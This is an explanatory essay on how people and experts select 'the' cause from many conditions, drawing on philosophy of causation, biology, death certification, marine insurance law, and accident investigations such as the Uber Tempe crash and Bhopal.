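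This suggests why people tend to stop at a deliberate act when they trace a chain of causes. Someone with a goal will often find another way to reach it, so an explanation in terms of the goal can leave out the physical details. This would also explain why voluntary acts seem more sufficient for their outcomes. But a more robust cause can be harder to control. A determined arsonist is a more robust cause of a fire than a careless camper, whereas the camper may be easier to influence, perhaps with just a sign. If people prefer robust causes, they should trace a fire back to the arsonist more readily than to the camper, but they may do the opposite if they prefer controllable ones.

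### Near causes and origins in biology

Biologists call near causes *proximate* and distant causes *ultimate*. Ernst Mayr, in *Cause and Effect in Biology* (1961), asked why a warbler at his summer home in New Hampshire had started to fly south on the night of August 25. Mayr's proximate causes were that the shortening days had made the bird ready to migrate and that cold air with a north wind arrived that day. His ultimate causes were that warblers eat insects and would starve there in winter, and that the species had evolved an inherited disposition to leave.

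The cold air was the triggering event, and the bird's readiness was a background condition. The weather, a near cause, explains why the bird's mechanism for migrating operated that night rather than a week earlier. The ultimate causes, or origins, lie in evolutionary history and explain why the bird has that mechanism and migrates at all, when the owl in the next tree stays. The warbler itself may never have gone hungry in winter, but over many generations before it, birds that stayed behind left fewer descendants.

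People readily give either kind of answer when the question allows both. In an experiment Lombrozo published in 2009, participants learned, for example, about an animal that eats blueberries. The blueberries turn its feathers blue, and the blue feathers attract mates. When asked why these animals have blue feathers, participants could mention the blueberries, the mates or both. Later, when judging whether something was this kind of animal, those who had mentioned the mates gave less weight to eating blueberries than those who had mentioned only the blueberries. The explanation people gave was thus related to which facts about the animal they treated as important.

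Laland and colleagues (2011) argued in *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited* that Mayr's distinction encourages biologists to think of causation as running one way, from natural selection to the organism. Organisms often affect selection too. When a peahen chooses a mate with a showy tail, her preference is a proximate cause of that mating. But the choices of many peahens over many generations are also part of the selection that made the tails showy, and as the tails change, the preferences that selection favors may change too.

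If we write such a loop out generation by generation, it becomes a chain again, in which the same kind of event is a near cause of one thing and part of the origin of another. The two questions about the warbler remain different, but the criticism undermines the assumption that a biologist can answer the one about origins without knowing how animals develop and behave.

### When a missing step matters

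Leaving out a step does little harm if the step would have happened in almost any circumstances and the listener can't interrupt it. A jury told that "the shot killed him" doesn't need to know about the oxygen supply to his brain, but a surgeon who receives the victim alive does, because she can still stop the bleeding. Steps are also easier to leave out when the chain is familiar. People accept that exercising causes someone to drink water, because exercise, thirst and drinking seem to belong to a single process. They are less willing to say that the first step caused the last when they think of the steps as separate processes, so those steps need to be spelled out.

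Leaving out a link is more serious when that link is fragile. "The bottle broke because Suzy scratched her nose" is baffling until we hear about Billy's promise. Woodward observes that adding intermediate steps like this makes a fragile dependence easier to understand, because each link is sturdier than the whole chain. The added steps also show where the chain could have failed, since, as Mill saw, it fails if any one of its links does.

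In the kitchen example, someone who hears only that her bacon annoys the neighbors will probably give up bacon. That lowers the chance of annoyance from 59% to 31% on days when she would have cooked it. Keeping the detector from going off at all would lower the chance to 20%, because her roommate's cigarettes would no longer set it off either. She would still want the detector to work in a real fire, so the practical solution is one that goes off for fires but not for cooking. She would be unlikely to think of this if she knew only that bacon annoys the neighbors, because that statement, though true, leaves out the detector.

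People can also overlook such opportunities in robust chains, because of how they judge robustness. Woodward suggests that we usually treat removing something as a smaller change than adding something. Billy's promise could easily have been missing, so we think of the nose scratch as a fragile cause. We don't think of Suzy's throw as fragile when she throws the rock herself, even though a thick steel barrier would have stopped it. Judging robustness this way is sensible when we want to understand what happened, but it can mislead us about prevention, since most safeguards are additions.

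Woodward warns that calling a gene the cause of a trait can mislead when the connection depends heavily on the environment, particularly on how other people act. Children with phenylketonuria inherit an inability to break down phenylalanine, a component of most protein. On an ordinary diet, phenylalanine builds up in the blood and damages the developing brain. Before doctors had a treatment, "the inherited defect causes the brain damage" described a highly robust relationship, because every child eats protein. But the statement leaves out the diet, and a low-phenylalanine diet begun soon after birth now prevents most of the damage.

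## Whether selected causes differ in nature from the rest

Doctors call phenylketonuria a genetic disease, although the brain damage requires both the inherited defect and phenylalanine in the diet. We may single out the defect because it is a different kind of cause from the phenylalanine, or only because it interests us more.

Mill thought that only the whole set of conditions was the cause, so he would have said that the selected condition only interests us more. David Lewis counted each condition as a cause in its own right. In his 1973 paper "Causation", one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first, or if a chain of such dependences links them. The damage depends in this way on both the defect and the food. Lewis knew that people single out causes that are abnormal or controllable, or that they just want to talk about. Bebb and Beebee, in *Causal selection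 and egalitarianism*, quote his dismissal of the subject: "I have nothing to say about these principles of invidious discrimination."

### A selective concept of cause

Bebb and Beebee use the name *egalitarianism* for the view that our ordinary concept of causation treats all causes alike. They care about it because they want to know whether causation is a *natural relation*, one that holds regardless of our interests and inquiries. Distance is a natural relation, since two towns are ten miles apart whether or not anyone plans to travel between them.

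Jack and the Queen both failed to water the plant that died, but only Jack had promised to. If people are right that his failure caused the death and hers did not, the promise must make the difference. If she had promised instead, her failure would have been the cause, even if both of them had spent the day exactly as they did. The cause of the plant's death would then depend partly on a human convention, so causation would not be a natural relation.

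This argument depends on three assumptions. The first is that people believe what they say about Jack and the Queen, the second is that they are right, and the third is that philosophers are studying the same relation that people talk about when they use the word "cause". Someone who rejects the third can hold that causation is a natural relation and that ordinary speakers have something slightly different in mind. Bebb and Beebee set this option aside and concentrate on the first two.

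Psychology alone may not tell us whether people are right. Hitchcock and Knobe trace the judgment about Jack to how readily people imagine him keeping his promise. They regard the judgment as a competent use of the concept of causation because it directs attention to the behavior most worth changing. Blanchard and Schaffer accept this explanation but regard the judgment as the result of a bias, like those that distort judgments of probability.

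An experiment by Samland and Waldmann, which Bebb and Beebee describe, looks more promising. Tom, a gardener, has read that two insecticides can kill plants if someone uses both, so he forbids his assistants to use one of them. Alex sprays the permitted chemical, Benni sprays the forbidden one, and the plants dry up. People who read this as a story rated Benni's spraying as more of a cause than Alex's. Others learned what the chemicals did from a series of slides, and their ratings for the two men's spraying did not differ significantly.

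Bebb and Beebee infer that one group must have been wrong, because both were judging the same situation. This inference holds only if both groups were answering the same question. Samland and Waldmann think the story led people to say who was accountable, while the slides led them to think about how the chemicals worked.

Researchers can more easily test whether people believe what they say, but the results conflict. In a 2015 study by Clarke and colleagues, participants read about a collision at an intersection. One driver, Greta, had entered without breaking any rule, while another had run a red light. Participants rated whether each driver was "one of the causes", a wording that allows for other causes. Some were first reminded that the collision had many causes and would not have happened without Greta. The reminder had no effect, and only 38% of participants agreed even slightly that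 she was one of the causes.

In an unpublished study by Wesley Buckwalter, by contrast, a computer deleted some emails because two people had logged on, one of them against the rules. Participants could attribute the deletion to either login or to both, and over 90% chose both. In the similar login story used by Reuter and colleagues, most people named only the rule-breaker, although they too could have chosen both. Buckwalter asked what the deletion happened *because of*, whereas Reuter and colleagues asked *who caused* the outcome. The stories also differed, but the contrast suggests that people understand "who caused it?" as a request for more than a list of what the outcome depended on.

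*Actual Causation* (Fischer 2021) describes a linguistic test by Schaffer that supports the opposite view. A referee who praises only a philosopher's handwriting implies that her philosophy is poor, but he can cancel the implication by saying he doesn't mean that. If "the oxygen caused the forest fire" were true but misleading, a speaker should likewise be able to correct the misleading impression by adding that the lightning also played a role. Schaffer thinks people don't talk like this, which suggests that they consider the sentence false. However, the test relies on his own sense of what sounds natural in English, and "the oxygen was one of the causes" seems to need much less correction.

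### Several questions about one disease

Woodward thinks Bebb and Beebee's worry arises only if all causal judgments share a single concept. In his view, there are many kinds of causal judgment, which answer different questions, and selective judgments are one kind.

Suppose that screening finds 98% of babies with phenylketonuria, and that every baby it finds gets a diet that completely prevents the damage. The defect's *total effect*, along all paths together, is to raise a child's risk of damage from zero to only 2%, because the defect also leads to a positive test and so to the protective diet. Its *direct effect* excludes the path through the diet. If every child were kept on ordinary food, the defect would raise the risk from zero to nearly 100%.

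Both answers are correct, and neither changes if the defect becomes rarer. Which factor a doctor should try to change is a separate question, and its answer may well depend on what is rare, difficult or forbidden. Our interests determine which of these questions we ask, but not the answers. A carpenter may want to know a table's length and a removal man its weight, but both measurements are still objective.

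Woodward adds that selection presupposes another kind of judgment, because we select only from factors that we already consider relevant. This brings him closer to Lewis, but he denies that a single egalitarian concept underlies all the judgments that aren't selective.

This answers the most alarming version of the worry. A researcher can find out what the defect does on an ordinary diet without knowing anything about promises, even if promises affect whom people blame for a dead plant. This answer leaves open whether "the Queen's failure caused the plant's death" is false, or true but irrelevant to what people were asking.

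### What varied among the children

Biologists have a version of this dispute, because geneticists often explain a trait by its genes and treat the rest of the cell as background. In *Causes that Make a Difference*, Waters (2007) discusses the objection that the rest of the cell is just as necessary, so the preference for genes reflects a bias rather than a real difference. Waters replies by looking for the *actual difference-maker*, a factor that actually varied in some population and whose variation at least partly accounts for the variation in the trait.

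Franklin-Hall, in *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy*, illustrates the idea with fruit flies. In one population, some flies have red eyes and others purple, and they differ in a single gene, which is the actual difference-maker. A second population consists of one of the red-eyed flies and others that have the same genes but grew up at different temperatures. If temperature also affects eye color, it is the actual difference-maker in this second population.

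The same thing happens with phenylketonuria:

| Children compared | Inherited defect | Phenylalanine in diet | Actual difference-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| All children, before there was a treatment | Varies | Everyone eats plenty | Defect |
| Children with the defect, some of them treated | Everyone has it | Varies | Diet |
| All children, with screening that misses a few | Varies | Varies | Both |
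| All children, with screening that misses nobody | Varies | Varies | None, since nobody is damaged |

A child whom screening misses today belongs to both the second group and the third. The actual difference-maker is the diet alone when we compare her with the second group, and the diet and the defect together when we compare her with the third, although what happened in her body is the same in both cases.

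This dependence on a population is a fact about the world. Nobody could make diet the difference-maker in the first group by taking an interest in nutrition, because every child in it ate plenty of phenylalanine. Fischer similarly argues that normality depends on the population, but that once we have chosen one, we can measure objectively how unusual something is in it. Bebb and Beebee still think statistical normality depends on us, because our inquiry determines which population we choose.

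The disagreement is smaller than it looks. The claim that diet made the difference is incomplete until we specify a population, and our interests determine which one we choose. Once we specify one, such as children with the defect, the claim is true or false regardless of anyone's interests.

Some philosophers complete causal statements about single cases by adding contrasts. Suppose 20 mg of a poison is enough to kill, and an assassin gives her victim 25 mg. Giving 25 mg *rather than none* caused his death, but giving 25 mg *rather than 20 mg* did not. Both statements are true whichever one the assassin is thinking about, and Bebb and Beebee accept that contrastive causation could be a natural relation. But they point out that contrasts don't explain why people blame the professor for the missing pens and not the assistant, because the obvious alternative for both is not taking a pen.

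It is less clear how the actual difference-maker in a population bears on one child's case. Franklin-Hall notes that Waters seems to want to explain why eye color *differs* across a population, rather than why one fly's eyes are red. A gene can account for a difference between flies that are otherwise alike, but one child's brain damage required both the defect and the food, whatever other children were eating. Northcott (2009), in *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?*, grants that researchers may sometimes be right to focus on genes, but denies that Waters's account refutes the claim of parity among causes, which seems right for the single child.

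### Cheap explanations of stable outcomes

Franklin-Hall also objects to accounts like Waters's because people seem to select causes without thinking of any population. When a brick breaks a window, for example, they mention the throw and ignore the absence of a wall in the way. A defender can always reply that people had a population in mind without saying so, but then the defender can choose a population to fit the verdict as easily as one can choose a normality ordering to fit it.

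In her own account, a good explanation makes the outcome as stable as possible while saying as little as possible. Its *cost* is the number of ways the world might have been that it rules out. Saying that there was enough oxygen for a fire costs little, while giving the position of every oxygen molecule costs a great deal. Its benefit, which she calls the *stability boost*, takes three steps to work out:

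1. Imagine many versions of the past, each with some small physical change, and count those in which the outcome still happens.
2. Wherever the change has removed the factor that the explanation cites, put the factor back and let events run on.
3. Count again. The increase is the stability boost.

The best explanation has the highest ratio of stability boost to cost. It usually cites something that could easily not have happened but that made the outcome nearly certain once it did. The oxygen in a forest adds little stability to a fire because it would have been there anyway.

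Consider again the child whom screening missed. Each of her parents carries one faulty copy of the gene, so any child of theirs has a one in four chance of inheriting two and having the disease. As before, screening finds 98% of such babies. Imagine 200 versions of the past, with the small changes beginning either before her conception or between her birth and the test. We should expect brain damage in this many of them:

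| Factor put back | Changes begin before conception | Changes begin after birth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 |
| Defect | 4 | 4 |
| Ordinary diet | 50 | 200 |
| Both | 200 | 200 |

If the changes begin after birth, she has the defect in every version, so citing it adds nothing. The ordinary diet alone gives a boost of 196, and adding the defect would only make the explanation longer. If the changes begin before conception, the diet gives a boost of 49, the defect 3, and the two together 199. Even if we halve the boost for the pair because it cites two factors, it is still larger than the boost from either factor alone. If she had been born before there was a treatment, she would have eaten ordinary food in every version, and only the defect could have given a boost.

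The best explanation therefore depends on how far back we start. In this paper Franklin-Hall says only that the changes happen at some earlier time, and she takes no stand on whether the set of imagined versions is objective. She objected that in Waters's account the choice of population determines which cause gets selected, but the choice of starting point could do the same in hers.

Franklin-Hall's account is most persuasive where a system has something like a switch. A mammal's sex normally depends on a chromosome from its father, while a turtle's depends on the egg's temperature during a certain period. Genes and surroundings are necessary in both animals. But the mammal could easily have received the other chromosome, and the turtle's egg could easily have been lying somewhere slightly warmer. She therefore rejects both the view that all the factors in an organism's development explain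 it equally well and the view that genes always come first.

She concedes that some events have no such switch. An angry driver speeds along a wet road, hits a bump and crashes into a barn. A policeman may name the speed as the cause, and a psychologist the anger. Neither made the crash nearly certain, so a complete explanation would cite several factors together. She accepts that context determines which part of that explanation people mention.

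### Regular choices and lesser causes

The experiments on timing and norms refute Mill's claim that selection is capricious, if "capricious" means that people follow no pattern. They don't refute his main point, that selection depends on the speaker's purpose, since people often share purposes. Fischer points out that a regular habit could also be a systematic bias, so anyone answering Mill has to justify the habit as well as describe it. Woodward tries to justify it by appealing to goals, and Franklin-Hall by appealing to a trade-off.

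A good reason for mentioning one cause doesn't show that it contributed more to the effect than the others did. Newspapers follow a consistent and sensible rule in reporting trains that crash and not those that arrive, but the arrivals are just as real. Calling a disease "genetic" likewise leaves out the patient's diet, even when doctors treat the disease by changing that diet. Even Franklin-Hall accepts that background factors are technically causes, and she considers it implausible that they are an entirely different kind of thing from selected causes.

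Anyone who thinks selected causes are special in themselves would have to find a difference that persists when the population, the starting point and the speaker's purpose change. In Halpern and Hitchcock's theory, the professor is more of a cause than the assistant, but only because of the theory's normality ordering. Anyone holding this view would also have to say what the other conditions are, if they aren't causes. It would be strange to claim that the assistant contributed nothing to the shortage by taking a pen.

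Egalitarians need to explain why most people would not call Greta even one of the causes. They can say that people considered her a cause but didn't want to imply that she had done something wrong. Knobe and Fraser tested a similar idea by asking separately what a witness should say and what he believed. They chose a conversation in which mentioning the rule-breaker would have been irrelevant. Participants thought it appropriate for the witness to name the person who had broken no rule, but they were much less inclined to say that he believed this person was the cause. This result counts against the egalitarians, but the study was very small, and Bebb and Beebee knew of no wider follow-up.

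## How expert rules look past the last event

Most people in the experiments described so far had no special training and only a short story to judge from. Doctors, judges and accident investigators also have to name causes, but they can study a case for longer and have written rules for choosing. Some of these rules exist because naming the latest event is of little use in their work.

### The death certificate, line by line

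In many countries, the doctor who certifies a death fills in a form that the World Health Organization (WHO) recommends. The quick reference guide *Medical certification of cause of death* (2017) shows its layout. Part 1 has four lines, a to d, linked by the words "due to". The doctor writes the condition that led directly to death on line a, whatever caused that condition on line b, and so on. The lowest line used is for the *underlying cause*. Beside each condition, the doctor estimates how long before the death it began. Part 2 is for other significant conditions that contributed.

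Washington State Department of Health's *Cause of Death Certification Examples* (2025) includes this certificate, on the American version of the form:

| Line | Condition | Time from onset to death |
|---|---|---|
| a (immediate cause) | Duodenal ileus | 3 days |
| b | Chronic pancreatitis | 2 years |
| c (underlying cause) | Chronic alcoholism | 10 years |

The death certificate, read from the bottom up, shows that years of heavy drinking inflamed the patient's pancreas, and then the first part of the intestine stopped moving its contents along. INED, the French institute for demographic studies, explains that each condition should result from the one below it and follow it in time. The time column can therefore be used to check the doctor's reasoning, because the periods should not get shorter further down.

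Doctors filling in the American form are also told not to enter "terminal events" such as cardiac arrest. The heart stopping is the last event in the sequence, but it happens in every death, so it doesn't help explain a particular one. Mill's critic had made a similar point about the poisoned man's body.

By the standard of screening off, a doctor should name the ileus as the cause, since it predicts the death better than the drinking does. The form gives priority to the drinking because health authorities use certificates to decide how to prevent deaths, and they would rather break the chain near its beginning. An international conference agreed in 1948 to count deaths by underlying cause. The WHO definition of underlying cause includes the circumstances of the accident or violence that produced a fatal injury. For Mill's man on the ladder, line a might therefore list a head injury and the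 lowest line his fall.

The form also separates the two things that ordinary explanations leave out. Part 1 is for steps in the chain, and Part 2 is for conditions that contributed from outside it. The CDC, the US public health agency, reserves Part 2 for conditions that did not result in the underlying cause. If malnutrition let a patient's fatal infection take hold, the doctor can enter malnutrition on the line below the infection, as the underlying cause. If it only made the infection harder to survive, it belongs in Part 2, and official statistics will usually count the infection as the underlying cause.

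The chain of causes on a death certificate goes back only as far as a disease or injury, so the form has no line for the price of spirits or the job the patient lost before he started drinking. The CDC's definition also overstates how reliably one condition leads to the next. It requires the underlying cause to have led "directly and inevitably" to death, but many people drink heavily for ten years without dying of a blocked intestine. The same instructions ask for the doctor's best medical opinion, which more accurately describes what goes on the form.

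Doctors make mistakes in applying the rules. The University of Melbourne's *Assessing the quality of death certification*, a guide to auditing certificates, lists errors to look for. Doctors can enter several causes on one line, leave gaps in the sequence, put the causes in a medically improbable order, or give too vague an underlying cause. A wrong order is particularly serious. If a doctor put the ileus on the lowest line, a death from alcoholism would look like a death from bowel disease. The State of Oregon advises doctors to read "underlying" as "at the bottom". Staff who code the certificates then follow numbered steps in the WHO's *International Classification of Diseases* (2019) to find the starting point of the chain, so the doctor's choice isn't always final.

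### A torpedo, a gale and a cargo of bananas

Insurers need a single cause for a different reason. A policy covers some causes of loss and excludes others, so if a covered event and an excluded one both contribute, a court may have to decide which one counts. Lawyers call it the *proximate*, or nearest, cause. According to the legal textbook *Marine Cargo Insurance*, nineteenth-century judges looked for the cause nearest in time.

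The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected that approach in *Leyland Shipping Co Ltd v Norwich Union Fire Insurance Society Ltd* (1918). The owners had insured a ship against perils of the sea, but the policy excluded all consequences of hostilities. A German submarine torpedoed the ship 25 miles from Le Havre, and tugs helped it into the harbor. A gale then bumped it against the quay. The harbor authorities feared the ship would sink there and block the quay, so they ordered it to a berth inside the outer breakwater. For two days it touched the bottom at each low tide and floated again as the tide rose. Then its bulkheads gave way and it sank.

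The Lords held that the torpedo was the proximate cause of the ship's loss, so the owners got nothing. If the latest event, the sea sinking the ship, had counted as the cause, the insurers would have had to pay. Lord Shaw, one of the judges, said that it was "out of the question" to treat the proximate cause as the one nearest in time. He chose the cause that was "proximate in efficiency", which later lawyers called the dominant cause.

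In *Lanasa Fruit Co. v. Insurance Co.*, the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same rule to a cargo of bananas. The ship ran aground, and the bananas, which had been sound when loaded, rotted during the delay. Although the decay came last, the Court held that the stranding was the proximate cause. This time the policy covered the earlier event, so the insurer had to pay. Looking past the latest event therefore doesn't consistently favor insurers or policyholders.

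But "dominant" and "efficient" give judges less guidance than they seem to. An undamaged ship would presumably have survived two days in that berth, which suggests that the torpedo made the difference. The owners could still blame the berth, because the torpedoed ship might have survived in deeper water. The Lords thought that the ship had never escaped the danger the torpedo put her in. That view is reasonable, but it is a judgment about this ship that nobody could have derived from the word "dominant". *Marine Cargo Insurance* concedes that causation is ultimately "a matter of first impression", which judges form with the help of earlier cases.

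The policy makes the judges' task easier by limiting the choice of cause to hostilities or the sea. Without such a limit, they could trace causes back indefinitely. *Marine Cargo Insurance* mentions a remark from another insurance case that a man's birth indirectly caused his death.

### Where investigators stop

Accident investigators have no policy to narrow their choice of cause. In 1990, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen asked why they stop tracing causes where they do. Sometimes they run out of information. Otherwise, he argued, they tend to stop at something abnormal that is familiar enough to serve as an explanation, especially if they know a cure for it. Investigators who use this *stopping rule* look for what is unusual and what someone can change, much as people do in experiments.

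None of these reasons for stopping depends on how much the event contributed to the accident. They also tend to lead investigators to someone directly involved in the events, such as a pilot, a process operator or a train driver. Rasmussen observed that investigators typically conclude that an error by such a person was the "root cause". The error is familiar, it departs from procedure, and more training seems an obvious cure. An earlier decision by someone in an office may have made the error likely, but it is harder to find and correct.

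In an influential model, the British psychologist James Reason compared an organization's defenses to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. An accident happens when the holes line up and let a hazard through every slice. Some holes are *active failures*, such as an operator's mistake, which have immediate effects. Others are *latent conditions*, such as poor design or understaffing, which result from earlier decisions and may go unnoticed for years.

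Suppose four defenses each miss one hazard in ten, independently of the others. One hazard in 10,000 gets through all four. If a manager removes two of them, one hazard in 100 gets through. No accident happens that day, and when one finally does, the last active failure will be much easier to see than the two missing defenses.

The calculation underestimates the risk because the holes in real defenses are rarely independent. A company that neglects its equipment may also neglect its training, so a hazard that gets past one defense is more likely to get past the next.

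### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted its own driving system to a Volvo SUV, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents. In the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), investigators used the vehicle's own data to reconstruct the last few seconds:

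- **5.6 seconds before impact:** Radar detected Herzberg, and the system classified her as a vehicle.
- **5.2 to 1.5 seconds:** The system kept changing its classification between vehicle, bicycle and "other". Each change discarded the record of where she had been, so the system predicted that she would either stay still or move along the next lane.
- **1.2 seconds:** The system predicted that she would be in the SUV's path. Avoiding her now required harder braking than Uber allowed, and the system suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had introduced because of false alarms.
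- **0.2 seconds:** The system sounded an alert and began to slow the SUV gradually.
- **0.02 seconds:** The operator started to steer. The SUV hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding and still prevent the crash.

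Uber had also removed other defenses. It had disabled Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking during tests, to avoid possible radar interference. Thatcham Research, a British organization, later recreated the crash with a dummy and an SUV of the same model. With its automatic braking on, the SUV either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each vehicle from two to one. A camera recorded the remaining operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings.

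The NTSB's final statement sorts the conditions into a probable cause and contributing factors. The last row of this table shows some that appear elsewhere in its findings but not by name in that statement:

| Place in the statement | Condition | Event or state |
|---|---|---|
| Probable cause | Operator watched her phone instead of the road and the driving system | Failure to act, throughout the trip |
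| Contributing | Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all resulting from its safety culture | Lasting state |
| Contributing | Herzberg, impaired by drugs, crossed away from a crosswalk | Event in the last few seconds |
| Contributing | Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing | Lasting state |
| Not named | Misclassification, suppressed braking, disabled Volvo systems, removal of the second operator | Mostly design and staffing decisions made earlier |

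The NTSB put the operator's failure to watch the road first, even though the system suppressed braking after she had looked away. She resembles Mill's sentinel, because her job was to watch and she didn't. She was also breaking a company rule against using phones. The investigators looked much further back than most people would, but participants in the login study would not have been surprised by the cause the NTSB put first.

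Visual Expert, a consultant's website, criticizes the NTSB for ranking the operator's lapse as the probable cause and the company's failure to guard against it as only a contributing factor. The NTSB accepted research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation, and called the operator's distraction a typical effect of *automation complacency*, in which people who supervise a reliable system stop paying enough attention to it. The consultant finds the ranking surprising if such lapses are to be expected. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, voted for the finding but also called the crash "predictable and avoidable". He noted that the operator had made the same trip 73 times without a crash.

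Complacency can also cause one defense to weaken another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driving system mishandles one hazard in 100 and an alert operator catches nine of every ten it mishandles. One hazard in 1,000 gets past both. If engineers improve the system so that it mishandles only one in 500, but the operator relaxes and catches only half of those, one hazard in 1,000 still gets through. Blaming only the operator's lapse omits the fact that the better software made it more likely.

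The NTSB may have been answering two different questions with its two labels. The operator's inattention explains why nobody stopped the SUV that night, while Uber's safety culture explains why such a crash was likely to happen eventually. But "probable cause" sounds more important than "contributing," and the NTSB's recommendations don't follow that ranking. Two of the six went to the federal road safety regulator, two to Arizona, one to an association of state vehicle authorities, and one to Uber. None was about what operators should do, and the probable-cause statement doesn't mention the federal regulator. The city of Tempe removed a decorative brick path from the middle of the road because it looked like a place to cross, although the NTSB had not named the path as a factor either.

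News coverage complicates the contrast between lay and expert explanations. The NTSB released more than 400 pages of documents about two weeks before it voted on the cause. Fortune (2019) began its article by saying Uber's car wasn't programmed to recognize and react to jaywalkers. WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) also led with the software. After the vote, METRO Magazine's *'Inadequate safety culture' to blame for Uber's automated vehicle crash* (2019) and the safety magazine ISHN gave the most prominence to Uber's safety culture.

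None of these accounts led with the probable cause that the NTSB had named or was about to name. The software's limits and the safety culture were both lasting conditions. Readers could have learned about distracted drivers from other accidents, but the software was new to them. Trade magazines also have readers who can change a company's safety culture. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, helped journalists look further back. ISHN quotes him as calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber. So journalists don't always name the latest event, particularly when experts have just given them a longer list.

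### What experts add to the list

The three institutions show what experts do when rules require it, while experiments can show whether expertise itself changes how people explain a system. Hmelo-Silver and Pfeffer (2004) asked middle-school students, trainee teachers and aquarium experts to explain how an aquarium works. The novices mostly mentioned visible parts, such as the fish and the filter. The experts said more about what the parts do and how they do it, including invisible processes such as bacteria breaking down fish waste.

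A novice whose fish die may blame the last thing that went into the tank. An expert would also consider whether the tank had enough bacteria to cope with it. The expert has more possible causes to choose from, and many of the extra ones are background conditions or intermediate steps.

People also tend not to notice what is missing from their explanations. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers and flush toilets. After writing step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked, the participants rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this an *illusion of explanatory depth*. The drop was smaller or absent for facts, procedures and the plots of films, so people weren't just overconfident about everything.

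The illusion may help explain why people are content to name one event. Someone who feels that he understands the whole mechanism has no reason to look for the steps he has left out. It also suggests an advantage of the death certificate, since a doctor who has to write "due to" between two conditions may discover that she doesn't know how they are connected. The experiments are good evidence that experts can list more conditions and that writing out the steps exposes gaps, but they are only indirect evidence about which condition people would select, because neither asked anyone to choose the cause of an event.

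### Finding what the method looks for

Experts still have to choose from a longer list, and their training can narrow it without their noticing. In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (2009), Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel examined eight accident investigation manuals. All eight assumed a "complex linear" model of accidents, in which a sequence of failures combines with hidden weaknesses, much as in Reason's picture. The manuals directed investigators to human, technical and organizational factors, and to information. Lundberg and colleagues argue that the causes an investigation finds reflect these assumptions, and that each cause then typically becomes a specific problem to fix.

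They studied manuals rather than investigators at work, so they could not say how often investigators missed something because the manual left it out. This is still worrying without that figure, because an investigator whose manual has no heading for staffing levels may never ask about them, and nothing in the finished report will look wrong.

Cedergren and Petersen (2011), in *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations*, connect this to the stopping rule. They regard the choice of where to stop as arbitrary, so the causes an investigation emphasizes depend largely on what the investigators already assume about accidents. Those assumptions can be old. Hollnagel and Speziali (2008), in *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods*, estimate that methods typically lag behind changes in technology and organization by 20 years or more, because investigators revise a method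 only when it plainly fails to explain a new kind of accident.

This is a strong objection to the phrase "root cause", which suggests that the chain has a natural beginning that a careful enough investigator will find. It is a weaker objection to the findings themselves. Uber had cut the number of operators to one, whatever the NTSB's investigators expected to find. An investigator's assumptions determine which true conditions the report includes, and a second investigator with a different method can add more. The danger is that all investigators use the same method, as with the eight manuals.

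Even a complete list of causes would not determine which remedies investigators recommend. pslhub's *What you find is not always what you fix* summarizes a later study in which Lundberg and colleagues looked at how investigators choose remedies. Ideally, investigators would find the causes first and then fix them, but in practice other considerations affect their recommendations. An investigator may well recommend a barrier or a training course because the company will accept it, even if the findings support a different remedy.

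### Two explanations of Bhopal

In 1984, toxic gas escaped from a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killing thousands of people and permanently injuring hundreds of thousands more. Investigators concentrated on a maintenance error. A worker cleaning equipment had failed to insert a device that would have kept water out of the chemical tanks if a valve leaked. A valve did leak, water reached a tank of methyl isocyanate, and the reaction forced tons of the chemical into the air.

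The safety engineer Nancy Leveson thinks this explanation emphasizes the wrong causes. The plant's early warning alarms and tank refrigeration were off to save money. The scrubbers and flare tower were designed to neutralize much smaller releases of gas, and the water curtains could not reach the height where the gas escaped. Alarms sounded so often during normal work that employees could not recognize a real one. Managers had also ignored earlier safety audits.

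Safety scientists call the missing device and the leaking valve *proximate* factors, and the plant's design, organization and safety culture *systemic* ones. They still use "proximate" to mean near in time and place, the sense that Lord Shaw rejected for insurance. Leveson accepts that the proximate factors were causes but denies that they were the most important ones.

In *A Pragmatic Epistemology of Causal Selection in Safety Science* and a related 2021 article, the philosopher Brian Hanley argues that even if causal selection depends on purposes, we can examine whether a given choice serves its purpose. Safety scientists study disasters to prevent others, so we can ask which kind of cause is more useful for prevention. Hanley therefore thinks there is something to settle in the dispute, while someone who shares Mill's pessimism might say only that maintenance engineers like to think about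 errors and system designers like to think about systems.

For most of that work, Leveson's argument is stronger. Even if the worker had inserted the device, water could have reached a tank some other way on another day, and the same undersized scrubbers would have failed to contain the gas. The systemic factors are like the weak immune system that left a patient open to any of twenty infections. Working alarms and larger scrubbers would have helped against many different leaks.

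The proximate factors are still useful. Whoever writes the cleaning procedure needs to know about the missing device, and a worker can insert one tomorrow, whereas improving a safety culture takes years. "Poor safety culture" is also a less specific diagnosis than "missing device". Many plants with a poor safety culture never have a disaster, so anyone who names it as the main cause should be able to explain how, and by how much, it raised the risk. Leveson can do that for Bhopal by pointing to the alarms, the refrigeration and the ignored audits.

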